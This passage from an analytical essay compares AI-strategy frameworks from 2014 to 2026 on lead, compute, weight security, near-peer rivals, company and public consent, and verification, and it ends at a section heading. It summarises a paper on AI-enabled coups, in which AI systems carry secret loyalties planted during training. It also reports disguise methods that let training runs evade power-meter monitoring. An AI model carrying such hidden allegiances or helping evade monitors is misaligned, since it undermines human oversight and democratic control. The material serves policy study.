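Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry more resilient. He wants the country to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that no rival would expect a first strike to succeed, whereas MAIM requires that infrastructure to remain vulnerable to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

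Resilience looks safer than MAIM if takeoff is gradual, because it doesn't require anyone to threaten war over uncertain intelligence. But in a fast takeoff, the same defenses could protect a country while it tried to gain a strategic monopoly, and concealment would make its rivals more afraid. Mazarr accepts that governments may act on their beliefs about takeoff even if those beliefs are wrong. The recent acceleration Amodei described makes it riskier to assume that all governments will expect a gradual takeoff.

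## How has the set of variables grown since 2014?

The table applies the four marks to six works in order of date: Bostrom's book, Dafoe's research agenda, Aschenbrenner's essay, Martin and colleagues' comparison of strategies, Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence strategy, and *AI 2027*.

| Variable | Bostrom (2014) | Dafoe (2018) | Aschenbrenner (June 2024) | Martin and colleagues (Dec. 2024) | Hendrycks and colleagues (March 2025) | *AI 2027* (April 2025) |
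|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | varied | varied | varied | varied | varied | assumed |
| Takeoff speed | varied | varied | varied | varied | varied | assumed |
| Timelines | mentioned | varied | assumed | varied | mentioned | assumed |
| Alignment difficulty | assumed | varied | assumed | varied | varied | assumed |
| Number of near-peers | varied | mentioned | assumed | mentioned | assumed | assumed |
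| Leader's aims and trustworthiness | varied | mentioned | assumed | varied | assumed | varied |
| Project size | varied | mentioned | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| Observability | varied | mentioned | assumed | mentioned | assumed | assumed |
| Verification capacity | mentioned | varied | assumed | varied | varied | varied |
| Offense–defense balance | mentioned | varied | assumed | varied | varied | assumed |
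| Control of compute | mentioned | mentioned | assumed | mentioned | varied | varied |
| Spread of ideas between projects | varied | mentioned | varied | varied | mentioned | assumed |
| Security of model weights | absent | absent | varied | mentioned | varied | assumed |
| Vulnerability to sabotage | mentioned | absent | mentioned | mentioned | assumed | assumed |
| Speed-up from automated AI research | varied | mentioned | assumed | mentioned | varied | assumed |
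| Public opinion | mentioned | varied | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | varied |

Only three of the 96 marks are "absent", partly because one relevant sentence anywhere in a long work is enough for a "mentioned". A single overlooked sentence could therefore make an "absent" wrong.

### Four debatable marks

Dafoe is marked "absent" for the vulnerability of AI projects, meaning how easily a hostile state could damage a project that its owner wants to protect. He does describe surveillance of AI projects "with ready ability to shut them down", but he has in mind institutions with authority over AI development.

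The table marks control of compute as "mentioned" for Bostrom because his section on the effects of hardware progress is about how much hardware the world has, which affects when AI arrives and how fast it takes off. The table uses "varied" only for works in which it matters who has the chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues get the mark "varied" for alignment difficulty because the outcome they describe changes with the risk. They say that, without coordination, whether states start a recursion depends on how likely those states think they are to lose control. They also call loss of control "highly likely and the default" in a full-speed recursion, which on its own reads like an assumption about alignment difficulty.

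Dafoe lists several possible causes of sudden progress, including automated research and a large increase in investment. He concludes that sudden progress would make studying the order of AI abilities unproductive, which follows whatever the cause. The table therefore credits takeoff speed and marks automated research "mentioned".

### The number of conditions has hardly changed

Bostrom has eight variables marked "varied", and the next five frameworks have seven, four, eight, eight and four. Aschenbrenner argues for a single policy, and *AI 2027* follows one course of events to two endings, so both hold most conditions fixed and vary only four.

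The list of varied conditions has changed more than its length. Among these six works, only Bostrom's varies the number of near-peers, project size and observability. Seven other variables became conditions later:

| Variable | Mark in 2014 | First varied | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | mentioned | 2018 | Surveys in which AI researchers took early arrival seriously |
| Alignment difficulty | assumed | 2018 | Wide disagreement about the cost of safety |
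| Offense–defense balance | mentioned | 2018 | Fear that AI would upset nuclear and cyber stability |
| Verification capacity | mentioned | 2018 | The search for ways to avoid or end a race |
| Public opinion | mentioned | 2018 | Precedents such as Sputnik |
| Security of model weights | absent | June 2024 | Models that were expensive to train and cheap to copy |
| Control of compute | mentioned | March 2025 | The link between compute and capability, and dependence on Taiwan |

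Respondents to the survey Dafoe cites gave about a 10 percent chance that AI would surpass people at every task within a decade, and 25 percent within two decades. Dafoe also thought that AlphaGo, a program that beat champions at the board game Go, was the closest thing yet to a Sputnik moment for AI, though mostly in East Asian countries where people value the game highly.

Writers can expand a set of variables by naming a new one, dividing an old one into parts, or making advice depend on one that others had only mentioned. Security of model weights is the only variable in the table that is clearly new. Lead is the main variable that writers have divided. Most of the other changes involve variables that earlier writers only mentioned and later writers made their advice depend on.

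### A new variable: security of model weights

Bostrom considered how quickly ideas spread between projects, but a rival that steals a model's weights gets a finished system without building one. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the thief can also remove the safeguards and train the model further for harmful purposes.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) appeared shortly before Aschenbrenner's essay. It sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and describes a matching security level for each. A strategist can use the scale to ask which attackers a laboratory could keep out.

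The later strategies choose different security levels. Aschenbrenner's plan to keep China out requires the highest, while Hendrycks and colleagues aim only to stop terrorists and insiders. Citing the RAND report, they say that reaching the highest level could take years of extreme focus. They add that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them would send their talent abroad.

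Some of the suggested measures are cheap, such as giving fewer employees access to the model weights. Companies could also announce that their models contain hidden backdoors, whether or not this is true, so that a thief couldn't be sure a stolen copy was safe to use.

They think public release of a dangerous model could increase the risk of terrorism far more than theft by a rival superpower would. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and terrorists are much more likely than governments to use them to make a biological weapon. A strategist therefore needs to know who might get the weights as well as how likely a leak is.

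### An old variable in parts: lead

In 2014, Bostrom could measure a lead in months and compare it with the length of a takeoff. In 2018, Dafoe asked researchers to measure the inputs to AI progress for each important organization and country. He thought the main inputs were probably computing power, talent, data, insight and money. By 2024, Aschenbrenner treated the American lead as a combination of computing power, algorithms and the security that protects them.

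Suppose a leader has four times as many chips as its rival and algorithms that are five times as efficient. It can then do 20 times as much effective training. It could lose this advantage in several ways:

- If the rival steals the algorithms, the leader's advantage falls to four times.
- If the rival smuggles in enough chips to match the leader's, the advantage falls to five times.
- If the rival steals the weights of the latest model, the two are level for now, but the leader can still put 20 times as much effective training into the next one.

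Better laboratory security would protect against the first and third losses, and stricter export enforcement would protect against the second. A government that knew only that it was eight months ahead couldn't tell which of the two to fund.

### From mention to condition: compute

Two figures in Dafoe's agenda suggest why compute attracted attention. The computing power used to train leading AI applications had been doubling every 3.5 months for five years, while the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling only every three to five years. Over five years, the first grows about 145,000-fold and the second two- or threefold, so most of the growth in training compute probably came from developers using more chips and running them for longer. Governments can notice and control large chip purchases more easily than new ideas.

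The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed treating such chips like enriched uranium. They cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Their proposals include licenses that record who receives each chip, tamper-evident cameras in data centers, and checks that owners have decommissioned the chips they report as obsolete.

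A chip's response times could also help verify its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message from a landmark within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of it. Timing the chip's replies to several landmarks could show whether it is in the right country.

Their whole strategy depends on controlling compute, because they think deterrence would lose much of its value if rogue governments or extremists acquired large numbers of chips.

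The correlation doesn't show that chip controls would keep dangerous AI away from such groups permanently. Better algorithms let later developers reach the same score with less compute, so a group with few chips may only have to wait. The paper appropriately claims only that nonproliferation restrictions give policymakers time to make society more resilient.

### How investment changes the offense–defense balance

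Researchers have also refined variables already on the list. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the balance changes as both sides invest more in a conflict. They used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both, extra investment helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

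A simplified calculation shows how it works for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so on average it has

> 100 × p × (1 − p)

usable flaws. If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker has nine. At 50 percent it has 25, at 90 percent it is back to nine, and at 99 percent it has one. As an article in War on the Rocks explains, the defender eventually discovers everything there is to discover and leaves the attacker nothing to exploit.

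That point may be a long way off if one flaw is enough for a successful attack. When both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. Both sides have to find about 99.9 percent before that chance falls below 10 percent.

The defender also has to fix the flaws it finds, and the operators of critical infrastructure often can't do so quickly. If the defender fixes only half of them, better tools for finding flaws always help the attacker, because the attacker's average becomes 100 × p × (1 − p/2), which rises with p until it reaches 50.

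This affects who should have access to an AI system that finds software flaws. A government might restrict it at first and share it widely once defenders can search thoroughly and repair what they find. Hendrycks and colleagues' flow chart doesn't include that change over time, although a government could apply the chart again whenever the balance shifted. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defense program of the 1980s that spent heavily without overcoming the attacker's advantage.

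*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* questions whether shifting the balance toward defense makes states safer. It argues that technologies don't have a fixed balance, and that defensive ones such as anti-missile systems can be very destabilizing. A state that can block retaliation has less to fear from striking first.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, but a moderate offensive advantage is worse for them than a strong offensive advantage. When offense has a moderate advantage, states need large arsenals to deter attacks and any wars are large, whereas a strong offensive advantage makes war likely but tends to make it shorter and cheaper. If the model is right, an investment in defense that only reduces a strong offensive advantage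 to a moderate one could leave both states worse off.

### An old idea with new numbers: automated research

The idea that AI could speed up its own development is older than any of these frameworks. Hendrycks and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician I. J. Good, who later described an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom made it a condition in 2014 with his crossover point.

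A footnote in Dafoe's agenda describes the condition for an explosion using *a*, the ratio of each AI generation's improvement to the previous one. Progress explodes if *a* stays above 1. If *a* is 1.2, the tenth improvement is about five times as large as the first, but if *a* is 0.8, the improvements shrink, and an endless series of them adds up to only five times the first.

Dafoe also wanted forecasts comparing the cost of developing a system with the cost of running it. Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips and each copy needs five chips to run. When training ends, the company can run 10,000 copies on the same chips, which is the number of AI researchers that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. *AI 2027* went further and estimated how much faster research would go at each milestone.

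Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the single AI that rewrites itself with a population of AIs that designs the next generation. The speed of research then depends partly on how many chips the population has, which governments can limit. The paper also suggests tracking the share of compute that a project spends on upgrading its safeguards.

### What has dropped out?

Bostrom treated project size as a condition that could vary and allowed for small secret teams, but the strategies since 2024 mostly assume that frontier AI will require enormous data centers. Sabotage, satellite surveillance and chip controls all rely on that assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues allow that AI development may need less centralization and less computing power in the far future, and suggest that AI-assisted inspections could help then. If those needs fell sooner, several parts of their strategy would weaken together.

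Routes to superintelligence other than AI have nearly disappeared from the frameworks. Bostrom compared AI with routes such as genetic enhancement, and in 2018 Dafoe still listed genetic and cognitive enhancement among other technologies worth studying. In 2023 *Advanced AI Governance* included brain emulation, the digital simulation of a human brain, among possible paths to advanced AI. It also reported that recent attention had focused on giving existing methods more computing power and data. Hendrycks and colleagues consider only AI.

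Leaving out the other routes to superintelligence matters little if superintelligent AI is a few years away. It is harder to justify in a plan for a 20-year moratorium, because children born with genetic enhancements at the start would be adults by the end.

### Growth or selection?

The table shows little evidence that the set has grown steadily. Bostrom's book already includes 15 of the 16 variables, and Dafoe's agenda includes 14. Later strategies mostly selected from existing variables, assigned values to them and based advice on them.

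Some later ideas also have precursors that the table is too coarse to show. Dafoe separated technologies that favor attack from those that make it easy to destroy things but hard to capture them. A terrorist, for example, may want only to destroy. The 2025 flow chart includes the related question of whether the harm could be catastrophic. Dafoe also listed communication in natural language as one way to make AI systems easier to understand, which anticipates the role of readable reasoning in *AI 2027*.

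However, the choice of rows favors this conclusion. Broad labels such as "control of compute" let a brief early remark count as a mention, although nobody in 2014 was proposing that chips report their location. A table with a row for each of RAND's five classes of attacker would show much more growth after 2018. The table is also biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out early ideas that later writers ignored, such as Dafoe's question about the order in which AI abilities would arrive.

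The dates are uncertain too. Five of the seven new conditions appear in 2018 and none between then and 2024, but the table contains no framework from the years in between, even though Maas was already writing about strategic parameters in 2022.

Some variables stayed the same, but people changed their estimates of them. Dafoe's agenda cites Eric Schmidt's conjecture that AI in cyberspace would favor defense. In 2025 Schmidt co-wrote a strategy that describes AI as often favoring attack, especially against critical infrastructure. The strategy also opposes releasing the weights of models that could help make weapons of mass destruction.

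## Which facts about the actors are left out most often?

Most of those 16 variables describe the technology or the distance between projects. The people and organizations that would carry out a strategy get less attention. Five facts about them could change the advice: who controls the leading project, how many rivals are close behind it, whether companies do what their governments want, what countries other than the United States and China can do, and whether the public and the companies' own employees consent. The frameworks usually assume a convenient answer to these questions or mention them only in passing, and rarely leave them out completely.

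### Who controls the leader?

Bostrom, Martin et al., and *AI 2027* all vary the leader's aims or trustworthiness. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks et al., who each urge a particular policy on governments, assume fixed ones. Aschenbrenner bases this assumption on the American constitution.

A coup has traditionally needed many helpers. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the helpers' work. They describe three ways it could happen:

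- **Singular loyalty:** a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey that leader alone.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone with access to the training process gives AI systems a hidden allegiance. If those systems help to build their successors, they can pass the allegiance on.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people inside the leading project use abilities that nobody else has to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into computer systems.

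The size of the lead matters most when a small group inside an AI company has exclusive access to its systems, because the group gains much more power if those systems are far better than everyone else's. A head of state, by contrast, could fill an army with obedient machines without being ahead of any other country. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead and strict secrecy, which would also give a small group inside a company more power and leave fewer outsiders able to notice what it was doing.

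Some invented values show how this could change his recommendation. Suppose an American victory is worth 100 if elected institutions stay in charge and 20 if a small group seizes power, while developing superintelligence slowly with China is worth 70. Ignoring other risks, racing is better only if the chance of a seizure is below 37.5 percent. A government that wants to race therefore needs to know how well it can control its own project.

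To lower that chance, Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let auditors search for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems so that no group has them to itself. The last measure conflicts with Aschenbrenner's security plan because each additional institution gives spies another place to steal the weights from, so a government may have to accept a greater risk of theft to reduce the risk of a coup.

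The danger that whoever controls superintelligence will abuse that power varies between strategies, because they differ in how many people hold the power and how many others can watch them. The best defense of leaving control out of a framework is that every strategy carries some of this danger. An international project or a global off switch also puts somebody in charge who could abuse the position, and an adviser can't choose who will be president when superintelligence arrives. This is a reasonable objection to treating the danger of a coup as an argument only against racing.

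Experts do worry about concentrated power. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and other AI experts over two rounds in 2024. In the first round, 55 percent chose concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, more than chose disinformation or algorithmic discrimination. Only 22 people answered that round, and many seem to have been thinking of large companies' market power, so the result is weak evidence of how likely they thought a coup was.

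The White House reached a safety agreement with six technology companies in September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the agreement has internal teams and outside auditors check that each company's safeguards work as intended. These checks could catch an employee who had tampered with a model, but they offer less protection if the people who decide what the safeguards are for want power for themselves.

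### How many rivals are close behind?

The number of close rivals can't be inferred from the size of an actor's lead. Of the six frameworks, only Bostrom's varies the number of rivals. Outside the six, *Racing to the Precipice* also varies it, and in most of its settings more teams mean more danger.

A leader with one rival three months behind has the same lead as a leader with five rivals, each three months behind. If those estimates were exact, either leader could pause for almost three months to work on safety and still be ahead.

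In practice a company can only estimate how far behind its rivals are. Suppose each rival's true gap is equally likely to be anything from zero to six months, whatever the others' gaps are. The average is still three months, but with n rivals, the expected gap to the nearest one is

> 6 / (n + 1) months.

Suppose each rival is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to six months behind the leader, independently of the others. The leader's average lead over its closest rival is then three months with one rival and one month with five. If the leader stops for two months, it has a 67 percent chance of still being ahead of one rival, but only a 13 percent chance of still being ahead of all five. Aschenbrenner's advice to spend part of the lead on safety may therefore work with one rival and fail with five, where the leader would need a rule that bound all six developers. The difference is smaller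 if the rivals all learn from the same sources, because their gaps will then tend to grow and shrink together.

Near-peers also make it harder to seize power, because a group planning a coup can't have exclusive access to the most powerful AI if five other companies have something almost as good. But near-peers encourage haste, so whether someone should want more or fewer of them depends on which risk they fear more.

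Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks the leading models with an index that combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Another 17 models held it between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that recent leaders have improved on their predecessors by smaller steps, so a new leader may be only slightly better than the model it replaces.

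These figures count models, and a company's new model can take the lead from its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company led for at least 194 days. Some changes in the lead are also within the index's margin of error. The seven-week figure therefore overstates how often the lead passes between companies.

The number of near-peers depends on how large a gap still counts as near. In Epoch AI's June 2026 scores, OpenAI's best model had 161.3 points and Anthropic's had 161.0, a difference too small to mean much. The best models from Google and Meta were six or seven points behind OpenAI's, and those from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Z.ai were eight or nine points behind. OpenAI had one near-peer within one point, three within seven and five within nine.

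Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make counting harder still. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. That estimate counts an open model as caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. The gap is six months if the open model must score higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each give an estimate for cyber abilities. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones.

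| Followers | Abilities compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model, June 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months | AISI |

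The general figure for open-weight models may be too low. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that closed labs don't always release their strongest models. CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation center, also found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

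A follower can change the situation without catching up to the leader. When a company publishes its model's weights, any government, business or criminal group with enough chips can use the model. Firefox's developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI, an open-weight model from Z.ai turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A six-month lead doesn't prevent this kind of harm, so a strategy that counts only possible winners leaves out some of the actors who can do damage.

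One reason to leave out the number of near-peers is that the nearest rival usually limits how long a leader can pause, and the lead already measures that gap. Another is that Epoch AI found that every model to reach the top of the index since 2023 has been American, so a strategist concerned with China could treat the American companies as one national effort. In *AI 2027*, the president comes close to making them one by shutting down the leader's domestic rivals. Treating them as one effort works only if the government controls the companies or can take control in time.

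### Do companies do what their governments want?

Katzke and Futerman's game is between the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe states threatening each other, although they propose many duties for companies. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of AI development before the decisive period. Dafoe lists state control of companies as a research question, and *AI 2027* shows a company and a government making separate decisions.

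Replacing "the United States" with several companies can reverse a recommendation. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a country should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance, or about 11 percent, that its rival will do the same. Suppose Washington can't order its companies to stop, and China thinks each of them has a 60 percent chance of holding back, independently of the others. With four companies, the chance that all of them hold back is

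> 0.6⁴ = 0.13, or 13 percent,

and China should hold back too. With five companies the chance falls to 8 percent, and China should race. Each American company is as cautious as before. If the companies would all follow the first one to stop, though, the chance would stay close to 60 percent however many there were.

Deterrence has the same weakness. A Chinese threat to sabotage American data centers may convince the president, but it won't stop a dangerous training run unless he can make the company end it. If he can't, Chinese officials might mistake the company's decision to continue for American policy and attack.

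In 2026 companies slowed down without orders from the US government. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI also paused training of its latest models in September. Anthropic's delay lasted at least six weeks, which is most of the seven weeks that a typical leading model stays on top. These decisions show that a company may give up time in a close race, at least after a frightening incident, but not that companies would accept a pause of a year or more, or that one would hold back for long if a rival continued.

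On September 29, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS reports that Trump said at the event, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and predicted that there would probably be no second place. Amodei, one of the signatories, had called for slower progress less than three weeks earlier. A model with a single American player can represent only one of these positions.

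The accord leaves most of the decisions with the companies. It sets out four layers of oversight:

1. controls that monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

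None of these layers limits how fast a company may go. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common government auditor and prescribes no testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop the standards themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

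Voluntary agreements among leading companies can also leave out the followers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary program to review certain closed models for cyber risk did not cover open-source models. If the leaders slow down under such an agreement and the followers don't, the number of near-peers grows.

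Treating a state as one actor makes the most sense in an emergency. Governments can seize data centers, withhold permits, restrict chips and invoke wartime powers, and few companies could resist for long. Aschenbrenner's assumption may therefore be correct for the last stage of a race. It is less useful for the years before that, when companies decide how quickly to automate research and whether to publish their models' weights. Those decisions could determine how much time the government has left when it intervenes.

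### What can other countries do?

Other countries play minor roles in the frameworks. Aschenbrenner wants allies to join an American-led coalition. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss Taiwan mainly as a supplier of chips. In *AI 2027*, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, but neither ending depends on them.

Leaving out countries other than the United States and China makes more sense in a race than under an agreement to stop one. Europe hosts about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to *AI Preparedness*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain alone starts with 20 percent, so even a united Europe would be far behind it. But if the United States and China agreed to limit each of their projects to 2 percent of the world's computing power, a European project that pooled everything on the continent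 would be two and a half times as large as the largest project either country allowed itself.

So a treaty between the United States and China might be enough if other countries couldn't or wouldn't continue the work, but otherwise it would need more members. This matters for MIRI's proposed halt and for the long slowdown that Larsen and his co-authors want the two countries to agree on. The example exaggerates Europe's position, since Europe's data centers have many owners and its governments would have to agree to combine them. Even so, a share of computing power that looks negligible in a race can become important once the largest projects shrink.

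CFG tests policies for Europe against five futures. In "Plateau", progress slows and open-weight models spread. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Arms Race", the United States and China compete. In "Diplomacy", countries cooperate after a serious incident or strong evidence of danger. In "Takeoff", AI systems fully automate their own research. The evaluators began with more than 40 policies and kept 20 that they thought would do well in all five futures.

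Europe's most important problem differs in each future. In Big AI, it needs an alternative to foreign companies that could restrict access or raise their demands. In Arms Race, it faces pressure to join one of the two blocs. In Diplomacy, governments are negotiating rules, so its experience with regulation becomes an asset. In Takeoff, events move too fast for it to build new capacity, so it can use only what it already has.

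For a European government, access to other countries' models may matter more than the size of the American lead. There is little reason to include access in essays on the AI race written for US policymakers, since American companies own most of the leading models.

CFG also suggests that Europe could supply the technology for checking international agreements and act as a trusted third party. It recommends a partnership with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. If both superpowers trusted such a group, they would find it easier to reach an agreement. It is doubtful that both would, because most of those countries are close American allies and China might not regard their inspectors as neutral.

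A policy that does reasonably well in all five futures may not be the best in any of them. The ratings also come from CFG's own evaluators. The report shows convincingly that Europe has choices to make, but it can't establish that those choices would change what the United States or China does.

That gap is also the best defense of the two-country frameworks. The leading AI models are American and some of the closest followers are Chinese, so a framework that covers only who will build superintelligence in the next few years can probably leave Europe out. The omission is harder to justify in a framework that recommends a global moratorium or a decade-long slowdown, because either would give everyone else time to catch up.

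### Do the public and the employees consent?

Only two of the six frameworks, Dafoe's and *AI 2027*, treat public opinion as a variable. Apart from the leaked memo in *AI 2027*, employees get less attention, even though every strategy needs people to carry it out.

Public consent can decide whether a moratorium is worth attempting. In the earlier example with an 80 percent chance of easy alignment, a moratorium was better than racing only if its chance of success was above two-thirds. Suppose a moratorium has a 50 percent chance of success when voters are indifferent and a 75 percent chance when they strongly support a halt. Strong support would then change the advice from racing to seeking a moratorium, even with the same technology.

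Polls suggest that many Americans would not choose an AI race. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent of adults wanted developers either to wait until they could show that superhuman AI was safe and controllable or never to build it. Five percent favored fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and most respondents had probably not thought much about superhuman systems before. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on the issue, asked a milder question in June 2025. Half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

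Neither poll measures how much people would give up for a slower pace. Someone who tells an interviewer that superhuman AI should wait may still vote based on other issues, or may change their mind after hearing that China is about to win. Dafoe's Sputnik example shows how quickly public alarm can lead to a race. Pollsters could help strategists by asking whether people would still support a pause if a rival continued, if the economy grew more slowly, or if inspectors couldn't be certain that everyone was complying.

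Leaving out public opinion is reasonable if governments and companies will decide without consulting anyone. The experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues gave some support to that assumption, as they considered greater citizen participation in AI governance desirable but less likely to happen. The omission is less reasonable in a plan that needs public consent for years, such as a moratorium that has to survive several elections.

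Employees can act faster than voters, because they can refuse to work on a project, resign or tell outsiders what is happening. A national crash program depends on a few thousand specialists and would slow down if many of them stayed away. In July 2026 the letter *Pacing the Frontier* made dissent within the AI industry public, two months before Amodei used almost the same title for his own call to slow down. The timing doesn't show that the letter changed his mind, and his essay gives other reasons.

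Employees also risk less by signing a letter than by resigning. To estimate how far dissent would slow a project, a strategist would need to know how many essential employees would leave, how quickly the company could replace them, and whether they would join a more careful competitor or a less careful one. If the most cautious people leave first, their departure may make the project more dangerous without slowing it much.

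Employees also lose influence as AI takes over their work. A company that needs 500 researchers has to keep most of them willing to cooperate, but if AI systems can do the research, it may need only a handful. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about soldiers and officials in a coup. A plan that relies on employees to refuse a dangerous order is therefore most likely to work before AI research is fully automated, and least likely to work in the period that Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* consider decisive.

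### Why do these gaps recur?

Three explanations fit this pattern, but six frameworks are too few to prove any of them.

One reason frameworks leave out divisions within a state is that strategists borrowed models that treat a state as a single decision-maker, as much of nuclear strategy did. This keeps the analysis manageable. If two states each choose whether to race or hold back, there are four possible outcomes, but if each state contains five companies that choose separately, there are 1,024. The simpler model leaves out a company that disobeys its government, an employee who leaks a memo, or a president who uses the winning system against his own country.

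The intended audience may also affect which variables a framework includes. Aschenbrenner's essay and Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy offer advice that American officials could act on, such as securing laboratories or controlling chip exports. Those officials have less use for a paper that treats their own government as a possible danger. CFG writes for Europeans and considers access to foreign models, while Amodei runs a company and treats companies as actors that can coordinate. Bostrom, who wrote for general readers, varied both the leader's aims and the number of rivals.

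The third explanation is that these facts are hard to measure. A strategist can estimate a lead from benchmark scores and release dates, but no index measures what a leader would do with unlimited power, and anyone planning to abuse it has good reason to hide the plan. Employees themselves may not know whether they would resign. This explanation works less well for the number of near-peers, which is fairly easy to estimate. Epoch AI published its turnover figures after all six frameworks had appeared, but it was already clear by 2024 that several companies were building similar models.

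## Which facts about verification and control are left out most often?

Companies, voters and employees can all prevent a government from carrying out its strategy. Even if everyone carries it out, its success depends on whether the parties to an agreement can detect cheating, whether leaders act on warnings, and whether a developer can keep its AI systems within the limits it sets.

The frameworks generally omit how quickly anyone would discover a secret project and how small a project could escape notice, although strategists need rough values for both. They generally include the point that better checks would make agreements easier. Verification capacity itself seems well covered, since four of the six frameworks vary it and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on verification being poor.

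### What would inspectors check?

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that inspectors might check, including how a developer trained a model, which safety tests it ran and how much computing power it uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work matched its owner's description and that nobody was doing undeclared work.

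| What is checked | Question | Main methods | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Does every new chip go to a monitored site? | Tracking from the factory onward | Many chips are already in use |
| Data centers | Does anyone have a hidden one? | Satellites, electricity records, informants | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Training runs | Did the site do only the work its owner declared? | Power meters, taps on data cables, rerunning part of the work | Operators can disguise or divide a run |
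| Deployments | Is the model in use the one that passed the tests? | Secure activity logs, rerunning samples of its output | The strongest versions need more secure chips |

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. One is security features built into the chips. Two are external devices that intercept data or measure physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using these last three soon, but a determined state could probably get around the three technical ones until researchers solve several open problems.

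*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a power meter on a datacentre's supply cable. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls accordingly. The meter can detect this rhythm by taking two readings a second. If the operator wasn't hiding anything, five minutes of data revealed at least 96 percent of training runs.

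They also tried eight ways of disguising a run. Only one, drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle, often evaded detection. The most effective version hid training in 73 percent of five-minute samples. A full day of monitoring still detected 87 percent of these runs, although longer monitoring would catch few of the rest. In small experiments, the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

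The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per site, so a system that metered 1,000 honest sites would wrongly accuse about one of them. Some legitimate work, such as testing models in bulk, may produce a similar rhythm and add to the false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to an inspection, but it could be disastrous under a deterrence strategy if it leads to sabotage. These results come from a model of power use, and nobody has yet confirmed them at a real data center.

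### How large a project could stay hidden?

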